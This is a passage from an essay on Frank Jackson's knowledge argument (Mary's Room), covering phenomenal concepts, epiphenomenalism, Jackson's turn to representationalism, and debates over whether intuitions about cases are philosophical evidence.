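Papineau denies that Zombie Mary is worse off. She too would need to see something red before she could form the new concept, and with it she would learn something about one of her own states that her science had not equipped her to think in that way. Zombies would even keep feeling that their minds were more than their brains. He admits that we picture zombies as having no inner life, but says such creatures are impossible, since anything physically identical to us would be conscious. Chalmers replies that we can perhaps conceive of creatures that have some substitute for consciousness and know about it as well as we know about our consciousness. But the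 zombies people conceive of have no such substitute, and his argument needs only that they are conceivable. Murillo-Lara raises a different objection to the second premise. If sharing our situation requires having all our mental states, zombies fail to share it simply because they lack one kind, so they are the wrong creatures for the test.

Balog's reply seems better because it does not require her to say anything surprising about zombies. She agrees that a description of phenomenal concepts in physical terms won't explain what Mary learns. A description that mentions how experiences feel will explain it, but physics won't explain why that description is true. If physicalism is true, however, both descriptions are of the same fact. Chalmers has then found a second gap between descriptions, and physicalists who could accept the first can accept this one because it is of the same kind.

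Chalmers had anticipated this, and calls accepting such a gap the most reasonable reaction for a physicalist of this type. But he objects that it leaves the theory of phenomenal concepts without a purpose, because the theory was supposed to show that gaps of this kind are harmless and now contains one itself. Balog thinks the theory still serves some purpose, because it describes how such gaps would arise if everything were physical. Their views may be closer than they sound. A physicalist can use the theory to respond to Mary's case, but it gives others little reason to become physicalists.

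### Jackson's objection and the temperature of gases

Jackson had become a physicalist by the time he wrote about this reply, but he still rejected it. He continued to hold, as he had earlier argued using the example of water, that physicalists are committed to a priori entailment. Such an entailment can hold even if nobody could carry out the reasoning. For example, the centre of gravity of the universe follows from the masses and positions of all its parts, although nobody could ever collect the figures or finish the calculation.

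Defenders of the old-fact view accept that the physical facts settle what our experiences are like, and deny that we could deduce this from them. Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, replies with the temperature of a gas. Physicists identify this with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, the energy they have because they are moving. He sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Temperature in gases is whatever does certain things, such as making them feel hot. (We know this from our concept of temperature.)
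2. What does these things is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. (We know this from experiments.)
3. Therefore, temperature in gases is the average kinetic energy of their molecules.

Without the first step, there are two ways to describe what the physicists found. They may have discovered what temperature is, or that gases have no temperature, only moving molecules that do everything people once thought temperature did. More information about molecules would not settle which description is right. Jackson concludes that the connection has to come from the concept, and that without it we would have no reason to believe that gases are ever hot.

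The old-fact view, on which phenomenal concepts have no a priori connection with anything in physics, faces the same difficulty. Suppose that neuroscience one day explains everything people do and say about colours. A physicalist who holds this view says that the felt quality of red is one of the brain properties in that explanation. Jackson can ask why the physicalist doesn't conclude instead that there is no such quality. He describes a hypothesis he calls bare physicalism, on which the physical account is true in every detail and nothing is true that doesn't follow from it a priori. It explains as much as ordinary physicalism and is at least as simple, so he argues that physicalists have no reason to believe in anything more. They may say that bare physicalism is impossible, but that reasoning alone couldn't show this. Jackson replies that they could not know it is impossible, and that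 someone who thinks God exists necessarily must still give a reason to believe in God.

One answer is that we do have such a reason, because we know what our experiences are like. We don't have to infer how tomatoes look from a theory of the brain. But this answer should worry physicalists a little, because it relies on evidence that we couldn't deduce from the physical facts. Jackson thinks physicalists can't allow such evidence, since they believe the physical facts fix all the evidence. They can reply that the physical facts can fix the evidence without making it deducible, but whether that is so is the point in dispute.

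Other philosophers question the example itself. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that even truths about water don't follow a priori from truths about molecules, and Chalmers and Jackson defended the opposite view in 2001. If Block and Stalnaker are right, gaps like the one in Mary's knowledge are common in science, and hers is not evidence of anything non-physical.

### From a gap in knowledge to a gap in reality

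The two sides can agree that Mary learns a truth she could not have deduced in the room. They disagree about whether her inability to deduce it shows that something nonphysical exists.

To refute physicalism, Jackson's defenders have to prove that if Mary cannot deduce what seeing red is like from the physical facts, those facts do not settle it. For this they need a general principle that whenever one set of facts settles another, ideal reasoning could get from the first to the second. Even if the principle holds for water and temperature, they have to show that it also holds for experiences, and assuming this would beg the question. Physicalists who deny the principle have to describe how a wholly physical creature could come to have true beliefs about its experiences that it could not deduce from physics. They also need a reason to say that experiences *are* brain states and do not merely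 accompany them. Balog credits one argument for this to Papineau and Barry Loewer. If experiences are not physical, then either they have no physical effects, or each of their physical effects has two sufficient causes, or some physical events have no sufficient physical cause. Papineau and Loewer find all three implausible. Their argument does not rely on Mary, so a physicalist who uses it is weighing the thought experiment against other evidence.

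Balog calls the position a stalemate. Each side can defeat the other's central assumption if it is allowed to assume its own, and she doubts that any experiment could decide between them, since a dualist can accept every correlation neuroscientists find between brain states and experiences. She thinks only the overall simplicity and explanatory power of the two theories could settle the dispute. The stalemate lets physicalists keep their view, which is a disappointing result for an argument meant to win converts.

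## Why Jackson rejected his own argument

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument before he had found a mistake in it. In his interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, he recalled being sure that something was wrong with the argument but not knowing what. The argument concludes that Mary learns a non-physical fact. This would mean that there are non-physical properties, which Jackson thought could not affect the physical world. He defended this position in 1982, but by the late 1990s he could no longer believe it, so he concluded that the argument had to be wrong.

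### Qualia without effects

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes qualia but qualia have no effects on anything physical. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared such properties to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train. In 1982, Jackson defended a cautious version. He claimed only that the hurtfulness of a pain makes no physical difference, and left open whether the pain itself can make somebody cry out. He also thought qualia probably affect other mental states, because otherwise it is hard to see how anyone could become aware of them.

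Jackson argued that the hurtfulness of pain might not be what makes us pull away from a flame, though most people would say it is, because causes can seem obvious and still be the wrong ones. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist crosses the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back, time after time, but the image of the fist doesn't move the image of the head, since the projector and the film produce both. Similarly, one process in the brain might produce both the hurtfulness and the pulling away.

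Jackson then considered an objection from evolution. Qualia presumably evolved, and natural selection favours traits that help animals survive, which qualia could not do if they had no physical effects. He replied that a trait can evolve as a by-product of a useful one. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the coat evolved because its warmth helps the bear survive in the Arctic, and warm coats are heavy. Qualia could likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes.

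Epiphenomenalism also makes it hard to explain how we could know that other people have qualia, since their qualia don't cause what they say and do. Jackson answered that one effect of a cause can be evidence of another effect of the same cause. If *The Times* reports that the football team Spurs won, that is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reports it too, even though neither paper copies the other. A reader can infer the match result from the first report, and the second report from the result. An epiphenomenalist can likewise infer what is happening in a person's brain from their behaviour, and their qualia from what is happening in their brain.

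Critics could still complain that qualia explain nothing and that nobody can say how they fit into science. Jackson agreed, but thought we should expect this, because evolution equipped us to understand what mattered to our survival, and qualia that have no effects never mattered to it. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose science works well at the bottom of the ocean, and whose philosophers are convinced that it could describe everything. We would know that their science leaves things out, and some other creature might know the same about ours.

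These replies show that epiphenomenalism is possible, which is all Jackson set out to show. They give no reason to believe it, so that reason had to come from the Mary's Room argument. In 2011, Jackson called his defence of epiphenomenalism "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

### What causes Mary's opinions

Jackson came to accept an objection about what causes Mary's opinions. Suppose she sees a tomato and says, "So that's what red looks like." If qualia have no physical effects, her words have only physical causes, and the quale plays no part in producing them. The same is true of the trace in her brain that lets her remember red the next day.

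Some critics concluded that Jackson's 1982 position was inconsistent, because it requires Mary to gain knowledge from a quale that can't produce any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is that Jackson's epiphenomenalism allows qualia to have mental effects, so a quale could give Mary knowledge as long as the knowledge isn't physical. The second is that the objection assumes we can know about a thing only if it affects us, which may not be true of our own experiences. These replies remove the contradiction, but Mary's words and the trace in her brain can still be fully explained without the quale.

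In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), Jackson argued against his own earlier position. We know what it is like to see red even when we are not seeing it, because we have memory traces. A false trace would do just as well, so he withdrew his claim that a person must have seen red to know what it is like. He then proposed a rough maxim that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Mary's coming to know what red is like has a purely physical explanation, so by this maxim we should not think that she learns anything more than how things are physically.

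Jackson also explained why the newspaper analogy no longer helped him. We can infer one effect from another only when we have some access to both kinds of effect. *The Times* is evidence about *The Telegraph* only for somebody who knows that both reports come from the same match, and we know how newspapers get their reports because newspapers have affected us. An epiphenomenalist has to know that brain processes of a certain kind produce qualia, but on his own theory no quale has ever affected his brain.

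The maxim is open to dispute. Jackson called it rough, and a strict reading would threaten our knowledge of numbers, which don't cause anything. A dualist could say that we know our experiences by having them, not through their effects. This may be true while the experience lasts, but it is harder to defend for Mary's memory of red a week later.

A dualist can also reject the premise that Mary's change has only physical causes. Jackson supported it with a remark in brackets that dualist interactionism, on which mind and body affect each other, is false. Howard Robinson, who invented the deaf scientist, thinks Jackson gave in too easily. Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, points out that the knowledge argument implies epiphenomenalism only when combined with physical closure, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Robinson thinks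 we need not accept that principle. This seems to be the right place for a dualist to resist, but the dualist must then accept that non-physical properties make a difference somewhere in the brain, which neuroscientists could in principle look for.

Jackson came to think that the knowledge argument fails in our world but would succeed in some other possible worlds, where the physical facts leave out how red looks. He compared experience with motion. Suppose you know where an object is at every moment. If motion is just being in different places at different times, you can work out everything about the object's motion. But if objects had a further property that explained their changes of place, that property would be motion, and the list of places would leave it out. Only investigation can show which is true of our world.

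Jackson also kept part of the lesson he had drawn from his sea slug example. He still thought that physics might tell us only what things do, so that we may never know what they are like in themselves. But he no longer took this as a reason to think that Mary learns about this hidden nature when she sees a tomato. In 2011, he said that pains would hurt just as much in a world that matched ours in every physical respect but had a different hidden nature. Russellian monists, who explain consciousness in terms of that hidden nature, have to disagree.

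### Science and intuitions

Jackson opened *Mind and Illusion* (2003) by saying that most philosophers who have to choose between science and intuitions "go with science", and that he had "capitulated" and joined them. He was now confident that the arguments against physicalism went wrong somewhere, and wanted to find out where.

Jackson's remark makes the choice between science and intuition sound simpler than it is. No experiment shows that Mary would learn nothing. Jackson rejected the intuition that she would learn something because it conflicted with a theory, supported partly by the success of physical explanations and partly by its simplicity. A dualist may accept the science and still think that Jackson gave simplicity too much weight.

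His remark is compatible with case judgements having some value as evidence. He spent most of the paper explaining why the judgement about Mary is so compelling, which would have been unnecessary if such judgements were worthless. He also went on using judgements about what our concepts cover, as in his argument that temperature in a gas is whatever does certain things. His practice suggests that a case judgement is some evidence, but that a well-supported theory can outweigh it, especially when we can explain why people would make the judgement even if it were false. By that standard, Gettier's verdict on Smith and his ten coins stands, because no science contradicts it.

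### Redness as something represented

Jackson's explanation depends on representationalism, the view that the felt character of an experience consists in how it represents things. It starts from an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore, usually called the diaphanousness or transparency of experience. If you try to attend to your experience of a tomato, you end up attending to the tomato. The redness seems to be on its surface, and when your vision blurs, things look blurred. Jackson gave further examples to Sobrado in *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025). We tell a doctor that a pain is moving down our arm, although the pain does not literally travel, and we describe an experience as one of dots moving from left to right, although the experience does not move.

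There are two ways to explain what happens when something looks red to you. Moore thought that you are aware of an object that really is red, which philosophers call a sense datum. Jackson had defended a theory of this kind in his 1977 book *Perception*. On the other explanation, your experience represents that there is something red in front of you. That representation can be wrong, so nothing red need exist.

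Jackson now preferred the second explanation, because a red item in the mind would not by itself represent anything. Someone who holds up a red sample could mean that a car was this colour, or that it was any colour but this. Perception always represents things as being some way, and the sense-datum theory fails to explain how.

When we call an experience red, we are describing how things would have to be for the experience to be accurate, not naming a property that the experience has. In Jackson's terms, redness is an intensional property of the experience, not an instantiated one. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The difference in length is only in how the lines look, so nobody needs to search the brain for it.

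Jackson thought he had made this mistake when he was a dualist. He had insisted that nothing physical could be the redness of seeing red, and inferred that something non-physical existed. But it follows only that experience *represents* something non-physical, which physicalists can accept. People who believe in fairies represent the world as containing magical creatures, and this is consistent with physicalism as long as fairies don't exist.

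This works only if representation accounts for everything about how an experience feels. Closer To Truth's *Jackson’s Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* calls this the strong version of the view. The weak version claims only that perceptual experience always represents something. Jackson's first argument for the strong version is that any change in feel seems to change what the experience represents. If your experience of red becomes brighter, it represents a brighter surface. His second argument is that we can describe the lines on a weather map without mentioning air pressure, but we can't describe a visual experience without saying how it represents things.

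Critics of representationalism look for experiences that feel different but represent the same thing. Christopher Peacocke noted that we can see one figure either as a diamond or as a square standing on its corner, without any change in its apparent shape or orientation. Jackson replied that the figure looks symmetrical about a line through its corners when we see it as a diamond, and about a line parallel to its sides when we see it as a square. This reply is plausible, but it does not show that every such case can be answered, and Jackson left most of the rest to fellow representationalists.

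### Why red seems simple

Physicalists who accept this still have to explain why redness seems so unlike anything in physics. Jackson's explanation is that colour vision gives us complicated information unusually fast. We usually learn slowly about relations and quickly about intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of what is around it. A visitor to Chicago has to collect and compare many facts to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. But one look can show that something is round, because roundness is intrinsic.

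Colour vision is an exception. Jackson mentions the theory that it evolved to help animals find food in forests. If so, it detects similarities among edible things, and differences between those things and leaves, that are very hard to find in optical measurements. We get this information as easily as we see that something is round, so we take redness for a simple, intrinsic property of the surface. Since physics describes no such property, we conclude that it must be non-physical.

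Speed alone can't explain why people mistakenly infer that seeing red involves a non-physical property. Recognising a friend's face is also immediate and depends on complicated relations, but nobody infers this about the face. The difference may be that we can also see the eyes and nose that make up a face, while red seems to have no parts. Jackson's account needs this or a similar addition, and even then it is a guess about psychology that he did not test.

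The explanation leaves open whether anything is really red. If experience represents tomatoes as having a simple property that nothing has, then colour is an illusion. Or a tomato may have a complex physical property that is close enough to what we see to be called red. Jackson joked in 2011 that on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays he believed colour was an illusion. On the other days he thought that looking red meant looking strikingly similar to blood, strikingly different from the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and so on.

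### Seeing and merely believing

Beliefs represent the world too. With your eyes shut, you can believe there is a round, red object in front of you because somebody told you so, but this is nothing like seeing it. People with blindsight can correctly report where an object is even though they think they are guessing. If the feel of an experience is only a matter of representation, representationalists have to explain what is special about the way the senses represent.

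Many representationalists say that we need concepts to believe something but not to see it, since we can see thousands of shades for which we have no names. Jackson rejected this. He thought that anyone who sees a particular shade as distinct from others already has a concept of it, at least for the moment, and lacks only a word. He proposed five marks of sensory representation instead:

1. It is rich. Vision represents colour, shape, place, size and motion all at once.
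2. Its parts are inseparable. A sentence can describe a thing's colour and leave out its shape, but a visual experience can't.
3. It is immediate. Reading that there is a red ball nearby gives you a belief about the ball by way of seeing marks on paper, but seeing the ball involves no such intermediate step.
4. It represents things as affecting us. We hear a sound as coming from behind, and feel an object as touching the skin.
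5. It has a special role in changing beliefs. Experience is not itself a belief, and we may refuse to believe what we see, but what we believe afterwards depends on what we believed before together with what we experienced.

Jackson claimed that having all five marks is enough for a state to have a feel. He supported this with the example of picturing a goal described in a football report. We may have read only who scored, but to form an image we have to give the player a size, the shirt a colour and the ball a path, all in one picture. The more we manage to do this, the more the result is like seeing.

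When Mary leaves her room, she enters a new kind of representational state. If she thinks she has discovered a new property of the world, she has confused how her experience represents things with how they are. All she has left to learn about the state is how to recognise, remember and imagine it, so Jackson came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that she gains only abilities. But he added that he could not see how anyone could have known they were right without first accepting representationalism.

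According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear why representationalism should lead to the ability hypothesis. Jackson could have said instead that Mary's progress is an illusion and that she learns nothing. The five marks don't settle the matter, because Mary's black-and-white vision already has all five. They distinguish seeing a tomato from reading about it, but not seeing it in red from seeing it in grey, which is what changes when she leaves the room.

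In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson used the temperature of gases to argue against old-fact views. He also denied that Mary has anything suitable to refer to when she thinks that seeing red is like *this*. Yet *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), a paper against computational theories of consciousness, cites *Mind and Illusion* for the claim that he adopted the phenomenal concept strategy, the version of the old-fact view that relies on phenomenal concepts. Bishop and Nasuto also count his change of mind as support for their view that consciousness depends on living metabolism, but Jackson is a functionalist. He told Sobrado that a brain state is a particular mental state because of the role it plays, much as a piston becomes interesting only as part of an engine.

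### What it is like to represent red

Torin Alter replied to Jackson in 2003 that representationalism does not solve the problem. Closer To Truth quotes him as saying that even if representation accounts for everything about how an experience feels, physicalists face a new version of the Mary case that "inherits the difficulty of the original". Suppose Mary has learned in her room that ripe tomatoes put people into a state that represents the tomatoes as red, and that the state has all five of Jackson's marks. Anyone who thought she did not know what seeing red is like will still think she does not know what being in that state is like, because on Jackson's view seeing red is being in that state.

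Jackson can't answer this by repeating that nothing has the redness we seem to see. Mary may know that people's experiences misrepresent tomatoes without knowing *how* they represent them, just as an anthropologist may know that some villagers believe in a spirit that doesn't exist without knowing what they take it to be like. How people's experiences represent tomatoes is a fact about those people. If physicalism is true, the physical facts determine it, and Jackson, unlike most physicalists, believes that Mary could deduce it from them.

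In 2003, Jackson admitted that this would require a theory of what makes a state represent something and an account of what seeing red represents, and that nobody had either. The theories philosophers had proposed relied on causes, correlations and evolutionary history, all of which Mary could study in black and white, so he saw no reason to expect trouble. He blamed the lingering feeling that redness could not be derived from such a theory on the old confusion between the two kinds of property. But that feeling is the intuition he set out to explain away, and he can attribute it to confusion only by assuming that the theory will succeed.

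Jackson gave a better answer in his 2025 interview with Sobrado, because it explains what Mary already knew and what is new about the way she knows it now. When we see a surface as red, he said, we recognise that our visual system gives it a certain position among the colours, fixed by hue, saturation and brightness. Mary used to work out that position from measurements of reflected light, and now she can recognise it by sight. Her two ways of knowing it are like seeing in a mirror that your knees are bent and feeling that they are. This answer brings Jackson closer to the old-fact view than he was in 2003, though he still does not accept that there is any gap in what she could have deduced.

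The answer works only if the position of red among the colours is all there is to how it looks. Jackson thinks it is. For example, pink has to lie between red and white, and nothing could be yellow without being brighter than brown. Alter and other defenders of the structural version of the knowledge argument think that such relations leave out what the colours look like. Jackson also argues that people who insist on something more are relying on their beliefs and memories about experience, which are themselves representations. This is a good reason to think that representations can capture what it is like to see yellow, but it does not show that Mary could work out from physics what they capture.

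Jackson has therefore given physicalists a way to understand how the intuition about Mary could be wrong, but he has not shown that it is wrong. His case that it is wrong still rests mostly on his 1998 causal argument. Readers have good reason to expect that some account like his is right, even with the details missing, if they accept that everything Mary says about red has purely physical causes, but Robinson does not accept this.

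Jackson continued his exchange with Alter in *Does Representationalism Offer a Reply to the Knowledge Argument?* (2024). He agrees with Alter that physicalists should hold that the physical facts entail everything else a priori, and he still defends the representationalist reply. Alter answered him in *Replies to Howell, Jackson, Kind, and Montero* (2024). When Sobrado asked whether anything about experience still bothered him, Jackson said that he felt the force of his old views and sometimes had to remind himself of the case for the new ones.

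## The view that intuitions about cases are evidence

Jackson no longer believes that Mary learns a non-physical fact, but he still finds it intuitive that she does. Some philosophers think such intuitions are evidence. They hold that if a claim about a case seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it, though you may have stronger reasons to believe it is false.

Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, defends this view and illustrates it with a case similar to Gettier's. A driver has been passing what look like herds of sheep for miles, and he believes there is a sheep in the pasture. The animals are all white poodles except for one sheep hidden among them. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know there is a sheep there. The intuition that he doesn't know counts against defining knowledge as justified true belief, just as the intuition about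 Smith did. Bealer thinks philosophers use intuitions like these as evidence everywhere and are right to do so.

### What an intuition is

David Lewis thought that intuitions "are simply opinions". This is the simplest account, since it requires no mental states other than beliefs, and people usually do believe what they find intuitive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) shows with paradoxes that people can find a claim intuitive without believing it. It seems obvious that taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap. Someone who sees that repeating this would make a single grain a heap may stop believing it, even though it still seems obvious. People can also believe a claim without finding it intuitive. Bealer believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though the theorems themselves seem to him neither true nor false.

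On another account, an intuition is an inclination to believe. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that move us towards accepting a claim without making us accept it. This fits Jackson's present attitude to Mary well. But the account needs narrowing, because you are also inclined to believe there is a dog behind you if you would believe it on turning round, and that inclination is not an intuition. Ernest Sosa therefore counted only inclinations that come from understanding the claim. Critics answer that a person driving home in heavy traffic keeps all these inclinations even when nothing in particular is striking her as true. They think an intuition is something that happens at a particular moment.

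Bealer gives the example of a student who meets one of De Morgan's laws in logic, for instance that "not both A and B" amounts to "either not A or not B". At first it seems neither true nor false, and then suddenly it seems true. On this third account, an intuition is an impression of truth, comparable to a perceptual one. The impression can remain after the belief is gone, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to somebody who has measured them. In *What Intuitions Are Like* (2011), Elijah Chudnoff opposes accounts on which intuitions are beliefs or dispositions to believe, and holds that an intuition presents its content to the thinker as true. Bengson, in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, distinguishes such presentations from mere seemings and describes them with Edmund Husserl's phrase, "a consciousness of seizing upon" how the world is.

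Timothy Williamson looked for this impression in himself and found only a conscious inclination to believe Gettier's verdict. The disagreement matters because an inclination to believe something is weak support for it. A football fan, for example, may be strongly inclined to believe that her team will win. Impressions seem to give better support, at least in perception. Seeing a red ball gives you a reason to believe there is one, even before you have checked that your eyes are reliable. If intuitions are enough like perceptions, they may give reasons in the same way.

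Bealer also requires a philosophical intuition to present its content as necessary. When we think that a house will fall if somebody undermines it, we have what he calls a physical intuition, since we can conceive of the house staying up. He complains that philosophers have started using "thought experiment" for both kinds, when the term traditionally meant imagining what would happen under the laws of nature. The claim that Mary would be amazed when she saw the tomato is a prediction about a person, much like the prediction about the house. The knowledge argument depends on a different intuition, that she could not have learned how red looks from any amount of physical knowledge. A reader who vividly imagines her amazement may mistake the first intuition for the second.

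### Rejecting every intuition

Radical empiricists hold that only experience and observation are evidence. Defenders of intuition reply that nobody can argue for this without relying on intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any argument that intuitions don't justify beliefs needs a premise about what does justify a belief. We can't see or hear that a belief is unjustified, so the premise seems to rest on an intuition. If the argument is right, we have no reason to accept that premise.

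Bealer's version begins with an imaginary school of "visualists", who count only what they see as evidence. Their rule is plainly arbitrary, and he asks the empiricist to show that excluding intuition is any less arbitrary. Intuition also passes three tests that tea-leaf reading fails, because one person's intuitions about cases are mostly consistent with each other, different people's intuitions largely agree, and observation hardly ever contradicts them.

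The empiricist could instead build the best theory of the world from experience alone and check whether intuition is reliable according to that theory. Bealer accepts that this is a good way to discredit a political authority whose pronouncements everyone has accepted without question. But a visualist, who counts only sight as evidence, could use the same method to reject touch. Bealer concludes that the method works only against sources less basic than those used to judge them, and he finds it intuitive that intuition is as basic as experience.

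That last step uses intuition to settle how much intuition is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this defence is circular, as it would be to ask a crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable. It replies that we can't defend perception or memory without eventually relying on them either. It adds, in intuition's favour, that only intuition could support itself at all, because nothing we see or remember is about justification.

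The charge that scepticism about intuitions defeats itself is weaker than it sounds. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that intuitions are trustworthy, then use them to conclude that they aren't. Similarly, if a crystal ball foretold that every crystal ball would be wrong, we would not start trusting crystal balls. Defenders of intuition reply that the sceptic still needs some principles to reason with, and that he ends up with no justified view about evidence, including his trust in science. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace intuition with science.

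But this argument does little to support the verdict on Mary. It works only against someone who rejects all intuitions, or at least all those about justification. A physicalist can keep those, along with the ones about logic, and distrust only intuitions about how consciousness relates to the brain, without undermining their own position. Jackson's position was more moderate still, since he gave the intuition about Mary some weight and then found reasons that outweighed it.

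### Concepts or the world

Even if intuitions are evidence, philosophers disagree about what they are evidence of. Stich and Tobia's *Intuition and Its Critics* says the word "intuition" became popular in analytic philosophy through the linguist Noam Chomsky. When a linguist asks a speaker whether an unfamiliar sentence is grammatical, an answer comes to her almost at once. Linguists use her answer as evidence about the rules of the language in her mind. It should be good evidence, since those rules helped to produce it.

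Goldman (2007), in *Philosophical intuitions*, explains philosophers' intuitions in a similar way. Part of having a concept is tending to apply it to the cases that fit it. Our concept of knowledge produces our judgement that Smith doesn't know who will get the job, so that judgement is evidence about what the concept covers.

Hilary Kornblith objects that studying people's concepts changes the subject, because philosophers want to understand knowledge or the mind itself. A geologist who wants to know what gold is will examine gold, and will ask people what they would call gold only to find samples, if at all.

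Goldman replied that philosophers treat imaginary examples with the same respect as real ones, whereas scientists spend a great deal of money on equipment for examining real objects. Unless philosophers are "grossly deluded" or have found a magical shortcut, he argued, they must be studying something other than real objects. This is a good reason to think that intuitions reveal concepts, but it gives little reason to think that philosophers care only about concepts. Mathematicians also manage without expensive equipment, and few would say that they study the concept of a prime number instead of primes. Whatever is true of Gettier, Jackson's 1982 argument was about what the world contains. If intuitions reveal only concepts, he may have been wrong to rely on them for that argument.

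In 1998 Goldman and Joel Pust doubted that intuitions could be evidence about anything outside the mind, because nobody had a good account of how intuitions could be reliably linked to such things. Stich and Tobia distrust intuitions on other grounds, but they don't find this argument compelling, because for most of history nobody could explain how perception worked either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people who couldn't explain eyesight still had plenty of signs that it worked, because those who ignored what they saw ran into obstacles.

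In *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, Andow (2020) proposes that intuitions show what our concepts *ought* to be like. One of his examples is Tom, who owes others a fixed amount of unpleasant work at a soup kitchen. Tom counts past suffering for less than future suffering, so whenever he is about to finish his shift, he finds that he still owes more. On Andow's reading, our reaction to Tom shows that we have no use for a concept of rationality that counts him as rational. The reaction to Mary might similarly show that we need a way of talking about experience that is separate from neuroscience. Physicalists could accept this, just as they could accept that we need a separate way of talking about gardening.

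### Jackson on what our words cover

Jackson defended intuitions in his book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), published the same year as his postscript against the knowledge argument. A Harvard seminar handout, *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), gives his slogan as "Serious metaphysics requires conceptual analysis." By serious metaphysics he meant an attempt to account for everything in some domain with a limited number of basic notions. Physicalism is an example. Anyone who proposes such an account has to say where the things it doesn't mention fit in, or admit that, on that account, they don't exist.

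Physics textbooks do not mention free action, for example, so a physicalist who believes in it must show that the physical facts make some actions free. She first needs to know what would count as free, and Jackson thought she could find out by asking which possible cases we would describe that way. He held that our answers reveal the theory that guides our use of the word. She then needs science to find out whether anybody ever acts in a way that fits the theory. His treatment of temperature in gases has the same two steps.

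This view gives intuitions a clear but limited role. Competent speakers are well placed to say what they would call free or hot, but calling something free or hot can't make it so. The view also explains how Jackson could rely on intuitions in 1998 while giving up his most famous one, about Mary.

Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, questioned whether there is a theory behind our answers. Jackson argued that we don't sort things into categories at random, so there must be a pattern to find. They agreed, but pointed out that psychologists have other explanations for the pattern. One is that we store detailed examples and unconsciously compare each new case with some of them. Which examples we use depends on what we have recently been thinking and feeling, so the same person may classify the same case differently at different times. This mechanism contains nothing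 that could be true or false, and Stich and Weinberg wouldn't call it a theory.

Stich and Weinberg also doubted that Jackson could tell what ordinary people mean by consulting his own intuitions. He had written that everyone who presents Gettier's cases to a class is doing a bit of fieldwork. They replied that philosophy students at elite universities are not typical speakers, and that students tend not to dissent when a professor asks for a show of hands. They preferred proper surveys, which have since become a field of their own. On Mary, at least, the survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner suggests that Jackson's reaction was typical.

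### Bealer on what has to be so

Bealer makes the boldest claim for intuitions, that they are evidence of what is necessarily true, whatever concepts anyone happens to have. He denies that they could be evidence just by happening to be reliable. He imagines a creature that always guesses correctly about some very difficult mathematical truths because far cleverer beings on a distant planet have proved them and influence its guesses by telepathy. The guesses are perfectly reliable, but the creature has no evidence for them. Intuitions, unlike these guesses, must be necessarily tied to the truth. Bealer argues that understanding provides this tie, because part of fully possessing a concept is having intuitions about it that tend to be true.

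Bealer uses the same idea to answer a worry about evolution. We can try to imagine a species whose intuitions about what is possible are systematically wrong, but in a way that never affects its members' behaviour. They would survive as well as we have, so natural selection can't explain why we are not like them, and a sceptic might conclude that perhaps we are. Bealer replies that no such species is possible, because its members would not fully possess the concepts in question.

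This guarantee doesn't cover single intuitions, which can be false, as paradoxes show. Bealer claims only that people in very good cognitive conditions, with enough intelligence, memory and attention, would end up with mostly true theories if they worked their intuitions into a system. He takes no stand on whether humans can reach such conditions, though he personally thinks they could come close by working together over generations. Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, objects that even if Bealer is right about what it takes to possess a concept, it doesn't follow that we could answer philosophy's central questions by reflecting on our intuitions.

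Bealer also has to explain why we can use intuition to learn about pain when we couldn't have used it to discover that water contains hydrogen. He starts with a standard philosophical example, a planet whose lakes hold a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition from water. Most philosophers judge that the liquid is not water, which suggests that chemists have to find out what water is. Bealer then imagines a planet whose inhabitants behave exactly as we do when hurt but have nerves made of something else. We feel no pressure to say that they can't be in pain. He adds that people whose situation seemed to them just like ours might use "water" for a different liquid, but could not use "pain" for a different feeling.

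His contrast between water and pain seems right, but a physicalist can accept much of it. It counts against the claim that pain has to be one particular kind of nerve activity, a claim functionalists never believed.

### What the verdict on Mary would be evidence of

On Goldman's account, the judgement that Mary would learn something is evidence about our concept of seeing red. It suggests that this concept is different from every concept in her textbooks, and that having those concepts doesn't enable anyone to apply it. Most physicalists already believe this. To conclude that physicalism is false, one must also assume either that the concept of seeing red picks out something no textbook concept does, or that our concept of an experience reveals its whole nature. The intuition about Mary doesn't support either assumption, and the first can't be taken for granted because, as the example of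 Venus shows, different concepts can pick out the same thing.

Jackson takes the verdict to be about what follows from a physical description. If no such description, however long, would entitle us to say how red looks, then the physical facts do not entail a priori how red looks. This conclusion bears more directly on physicalism, but it needs two more premises to count against it. One is that physicalism requires a priori entailment, which Jackson accepts and defenders of the old-fact view deny. Balog (2001), in *Commentary on Frank Jackson's From Metaphysics to Ethics*, describes Jackson's project as choosing some facts as fundamental and then locating all the others with respect to them. The other premise is that experiences really have the quality we are thinking of. If they only represent it, as Jackson came to believe, physicalists need not find a place for it among the physical facts,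 any more than they need to find one for fairies.

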